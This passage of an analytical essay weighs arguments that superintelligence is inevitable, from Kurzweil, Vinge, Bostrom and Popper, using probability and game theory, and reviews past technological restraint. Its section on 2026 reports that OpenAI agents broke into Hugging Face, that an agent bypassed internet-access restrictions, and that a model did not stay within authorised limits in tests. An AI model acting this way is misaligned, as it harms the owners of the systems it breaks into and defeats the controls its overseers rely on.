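Fisher and Severini use a similar distinction to divide people who expect AI to transform society. "Strong transformationalists", such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the transformation is inevitable. "Weak transformationalists", such as Bostrom, think it is likely, provided that technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini suspect that weak transformationalists rely on the strong ones more than they admit. In his 2014 book, Bostrom rejects Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and uses surveys of researchers instead, but those researchers may have got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil.

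### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil has made the most ambitious attempt to show that the trend must continue. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his law of accelerating returns as a claim to prove that the Singularity is inevitable and not just likely. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, builds the law in four steps:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which speed up the next stage.
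2. Technology continues biological evolution, so its progress accelerates too.
3. As a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on it, which adds further acceleration.
4. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over.

The fourth step is the one that has to guarantee continued growth. Kurzweil supports it with the history of computing, which had moved through five methods by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A new method had therefore arrived in time each of the four times one was needed.

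Four successes in four attempts is a good but short record. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has happened every time so far, gives (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 83%, for the next transition, but only 50% for the next five in a row. The rule is crude because it ignores everything engineers know about possible successors, and Kurzweil could point to several that were already in development. But his argument would then depend on those particular technologies, which could fall short.

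His own equations also leave room for human decisions. If *V* is the computing power a dollar buys, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* is spending on computation, his assumptions amount to

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives knowledge a growth rate of *abN*. With constant spending, growth is exponential. If spending itself grows exponentially, as Kurzweil assumes, the growth rate keeps rising. If people stop spending, the growth rate is zero.

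Kurzweil recognises this dependence in the essay, but thinks that people won't stop. Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes him as saying that stopping progress would require repealing capitalism and every trace of economic competition. The difficulty of doing that is a reason to think continued progress is likely. But it also means that people could stop progress, so the law doesn't establish that progress will continue whatever they choose.

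His argument from the smoothness of the curves is better. He writes that every point on them represents an intense human drama of innovation and competition, yet the overall trend is regular. The effects of individual decisions might therefore average out, just as an insurer can predict roughly how many people will die without knowing which ones.

Individual decisions cancel out only if people make them independently. Suppose five companies are developing advanced AI and each has a 50% chance of stopping. If they decide separately, the chance that all five stop is about 3%. If a single law would stop them all and has a 50% chance of passing, that chance rises to 50%. Kurzweil's curves mostly track technologies that no government tried to halt, so they provide little evidence about what such a law would do.

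### Vinge's competition argument

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

The argument has the structure of a well-known problem in game theory. Two hypothetical rivals each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The illustrative numbers show what one rival gets.

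| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 3 |

Each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (10 instead of 6) or races too (3 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe the AI industry similarly. In their account, OpenAI or Meta would continue if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, and China would not slow down if the United States did. They note that companies kept going after more than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in 2023.

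But people can change the payoffs that lead to this result. Suppose that other countries impose a penalty of 5 on anyone they catch racing alone. If they always catch the racer, racing alone brings only 5, so holding back is better as long as the rival does too. If they catch the racer with probability *q*, racing alone brings 10 − 5*q* on average, which is less than the 6 from holding back together only if *q* is above 80%. Vinge is right that a law nobody can enforce would achieve little. Whether anyone could enforce one depends on how easily inspectors can detect AI development, which depends on chips and data centres and is not fixed by competition.

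The payoffs also depend on what the rivals believe about the danger. Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result. A government that believed this would no longer see winning as worth 10, and might not want to race even if its rival didn't. For terrified governments to race anyway, as in his scenario, each must think that winning is worth the danger or that its own superintelligence would be safer than a rival's.

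The phrase "someone else" also assumes another country could do the work. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation. Few countries are highly innovative, and those that flout international rules don't usually attract innovators, but many countries can copy a technology once it exists. A ban would therefore have the best chance of working before anyone builds a superintelligence, when only a few companies and countries can try.

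Vinge was less certain than his most quoted sentence suggests. He had written on the previous page that "maybe it won't happen at all", and he added that people are free to set the initial conditions, like someone starting an avalanche.

### "Whatever can be made will be made"

One reason El Louadi and Ben Romdhane give for the race is "Gabor's law", the idea that people eventually make everything that is technically possible. The law can't be refuted because it sets no date. It also seems true partly because people seldom hear about possible inventions that nobody built.

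The claim that every possible machine will be built must be false if taken literally, because people could build far more kinds of machine than the planet has materials for. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a more careful version, the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

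Bostrom restricts the claim to capabilities, so people can have obtained flight without building every possible aircraft. He supports it by arguing that general progress in instruments and understanding will make even a neglected capability easier to obtain, until a tiny effort is enough.

Falling training costs are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to ban superintelligence permanently. Suppose that training a superintelligence costs $1 billion today and that the cost halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $1 million, and after twenty about $1,000. A treaty would have to restrain only a few companies at first, but eventually almost everyone. The cost falls only if chips and training methods keep improving during the ban, so a ban that also covered those improvements would last longer, but it would do more harm to everything else that uses computers.

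Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or a capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though science in general continues. The second case is the one that matters for superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't prove that it can't happen.

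The conjecture would therefore show, at most, that the outcome is likely if effort continues, and it gives no date. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. He also points out that someone can see technology as central to history without believing that history's path was inevitable, since if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time or not at all.

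### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Popper thought that nobody could establish a claim of this kind. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because someone who could say today what they will only know tomorrow would already know it.
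3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

If superintelligence requires discoveries that nobody has made, no one can now show that people will make them. Popper also distinguished a law, which holds everywhere, from a trend, which lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so a trend that has held for centuries can change within a decade. Kurzweil's "law" is a trend in this sense. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of historicism, Popper's term for the belief that history follows laws that let us predict it.

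The second step only rules out predicting the content of a discovery. People can often still predict that some kind of discovery will come, or how well a future system will perform. In 2025, METR's researchers couldn't have described the training methods of 2026, but they correctly forecast that time horizons would keep growing. Vinge made a similar distinction in 1983, when he wrote that the technical route to the Singularity couldn't yet be predicted but was "not important".

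Bostrom answers that predictability is a matter of degree. Anyone who can rule out one scenario, or give good reasons to think one more probable than another, has predicted something. The distant future can even be easier to predict than the near future, as when we are unsure where a traveller will be in one hour but know where she will be in five. Engineers can also use known physics to calculate what a machine would do if someone built it, which is how people knew that space travel was possible before anyone had done it.

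Popper's argument therefore counts against claims of certainty, including the claim of inevitability, but not against probabilistic forecasts. The traveller example also assumes that she wants to reach her destination, and she may turn back.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecast can be far from certain even if each of its steps is very probable. If superintelligence requires five steps, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the overall chance to reach 99%, each step would need a chance of about 99.8%. No evidence about returns to research, or about how far AI could exceed human level, comes close to justifying that much confidence.

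The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to arguments of this form in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

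Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such results. People forget to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps, and they overlook alternative routes to the outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, and twenty give 12%.

An example shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that each of five steps has a 98% chance of happening if it is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. At the outset, each step has a 79% chance, the average of the two. Multiplying 79% by itself for five steps gives 31%, but the chance that all five happen is actually 49% (half of 0.98⁵ plus half of 0.6⁵). This is because each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so after four successes the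 chance of the fifth has risen to 93%.

The 59% already allows for this, because each 90% is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them is correct. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that top participants in a forecasting tournament broke questions into stages all the time and forecast well. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) connects Yudkowsky's analysis with research suggesting that people often make the opposite mistake and fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events at all. The sensible response is to use few steps and ask of each, "If everything before this had already happened, how surprised would I be if this failed?"

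Having more than one route to superintelligence raises the chance of reaching it. If two independent routes each have a 59% chance of success, both fail only 17% of the time (0.41²), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. Vinge used this reasoning when he named four routes and called their number another reason for confidence.

Routes that share a premise are not independent. If each step has a 90% chance of success and two routes share their first two steps, the chance of passing both shared steps is 0.9², or 81%. Each route then has three steps of its own, which together have a 73% chance of success. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.81 × (1 − 0.27²), or about 75%. Adding more routes that share those two steps could never raise it above 81%. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues more generally that adding up alternatives can overstate a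 probability, just as multiplying stages can understate it.

Every proposed route to superintelligence assumes that people will keep working on it. A new training method, larger computers or better cooperation between AI agents might succeed where the others fail, but each depends on people doing the research and being allowed to do it. A list of technical routes therefore can't show that superintelligence is inevitable without evidence about what people will decide.

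### When people have held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but didn't pursue it because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises the three cases its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held people back |
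|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, especially after accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the covid pandemic | Ethics boards can expect blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

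Some of the restraint was very effective. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering might bring benefits a thousand times its cost, yet opponents stopped even small experiments. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. Restricting the use of the technology therefore slowed its development.

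These cases refute a version of Gabor's law with a deadline of a few decades, but they don't show that restraint lasts. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened in 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Italy banned nuclear power, while France remained far more willing to build plants. AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so its list can show that restraint happens but not how often. Estimating how often would also require counting the cases where people gave in to temptation.

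AI Impacts gives several reasons why AI may be harder to restrain. A company that builds better AI can sell it, whereas the benefits of geoengineering and faster vaccine trials would have gone mostly to the public, so no company gave up trillions of dollars by forgoing them. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI is also easier to hide. Neighbours notice a nuclear plant under construction, but a data centre training an AI can look like one updating a search engine. Many researchers have already built careers on AI, so it is too late for the kind of taboo that kept scientists away from geoengineering. And if a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, restraint in most countries would not be enough.

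The incentives have also grown since 2023, when AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, well below the value at stake in two of its cases. In 2025, five American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure. Past restraint is therefore good evidence that a profitable technology can stay undeveloped for decades, but weaker evidence that AGI will.

### What companies and governments decided in 2026

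In 2026, two frontier AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused some of their own training. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

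In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety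 tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Other decisions went the opposite way. OpenAI restarted its large training run at the end of August and released GPT-6 Astra within a week. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after news that OpenAI had shelved its own. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), and the accord he signed with six technology companies that day was voluntary. In October, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, despite the summer's pauses.

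These events are strong evidence that the pace of AI development depends on decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could stop it for good. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable and someone who thinks people could prevent it should both have expected a few pauses after serious incidents, so the pauses barely favor either view (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The pauses were also short. If capability doubles every 89 days, a two-week pause leaves it only about 10% lower than it would have been.

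The shelved model counts against the strictest version of Vinge's argument, in which competition always overrides fear. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and its rivals kept releasing theirs. However, OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so waiting hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with nothing to sell. Anthropic had also shown in February how much competition matters. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

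Trump's refusal to slow down is evidence about what the American government will probably do while he is in office. It doesn't show that the government is unable to act, and a later president could decide differently.

A permanent halt would need far more than a series of pauses. If an international ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years would be about 8%. With a 1% yearly risk, it would be about 61%. The arithmetic that makes superintelligence less than certain also applies to preventing it, because a ban has to hold every year. Nobody has tried the most informative test, which would be an agreement that bound all the leading companies for several years while at least one of them could have gained by breaking it.

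### How a forecast can feed the race

Beliefs about inevitability can affect whether superintelligence arrives. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. People who think someone is certain to build AGI have a strong reason to be first.

Suppose, in the earlier game, that other countries always catch and penalise a lone racer, so racing alone brings 5. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back brings 6*p* on average, and racing brings 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above 75%. Two rivals who trust each other will both hold back and get 6. If each thinks there is even a 30% chance that the other will race, both will race and get 3. The technology and payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the expectations differ.

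A bank run works in the same way. Depositors who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Their prediction comes true, but the failure wasn't inevitable, since the bank would have survived if they had expected it to. Predicting an eclipse, by contrast, has no effect on whether it happens. When a forecast helps to produce its own outcome, the outcome depends on what people believe, so the forecast coming true doesn't show that the outcome was inevitable.

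Investment in AI is partly a result of forecasts that AI will transform the economy, so someone who cites the investment to support the forecasts may be counting the same belief twice. Some of the people who make the forecasts also direct the spending. Fisher and Severini quote Altman, who wrote in 2021 that technological progress would produce a future both "unstoppable" and "unimaginably great". He may be sincere, but investors who believe him have a reason to fund his company.

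A forecast can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. Chan and colleagues describe how an intelligence explosion could happen, partly to persuade governments to prepare for one. They ask for ways to "steer and constrain" it and mention coordinating to slow or forgo certain capabilities. If governments took this advice and no explosion followed, the warning might still have been correct when it was published.

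Forecasters can reduce both problems by giving separate probabilities for each choice, as in the table of three forecasters. "A 95% chance by 2040 if governments let development continue, and 10% if the United States and China enforce a ban" is more useful than a single figure of 90%. From the first forecast, a government can see how much its decision matters, and a company that wants to justify racing can't cite it as proof that the race is unavoidable.
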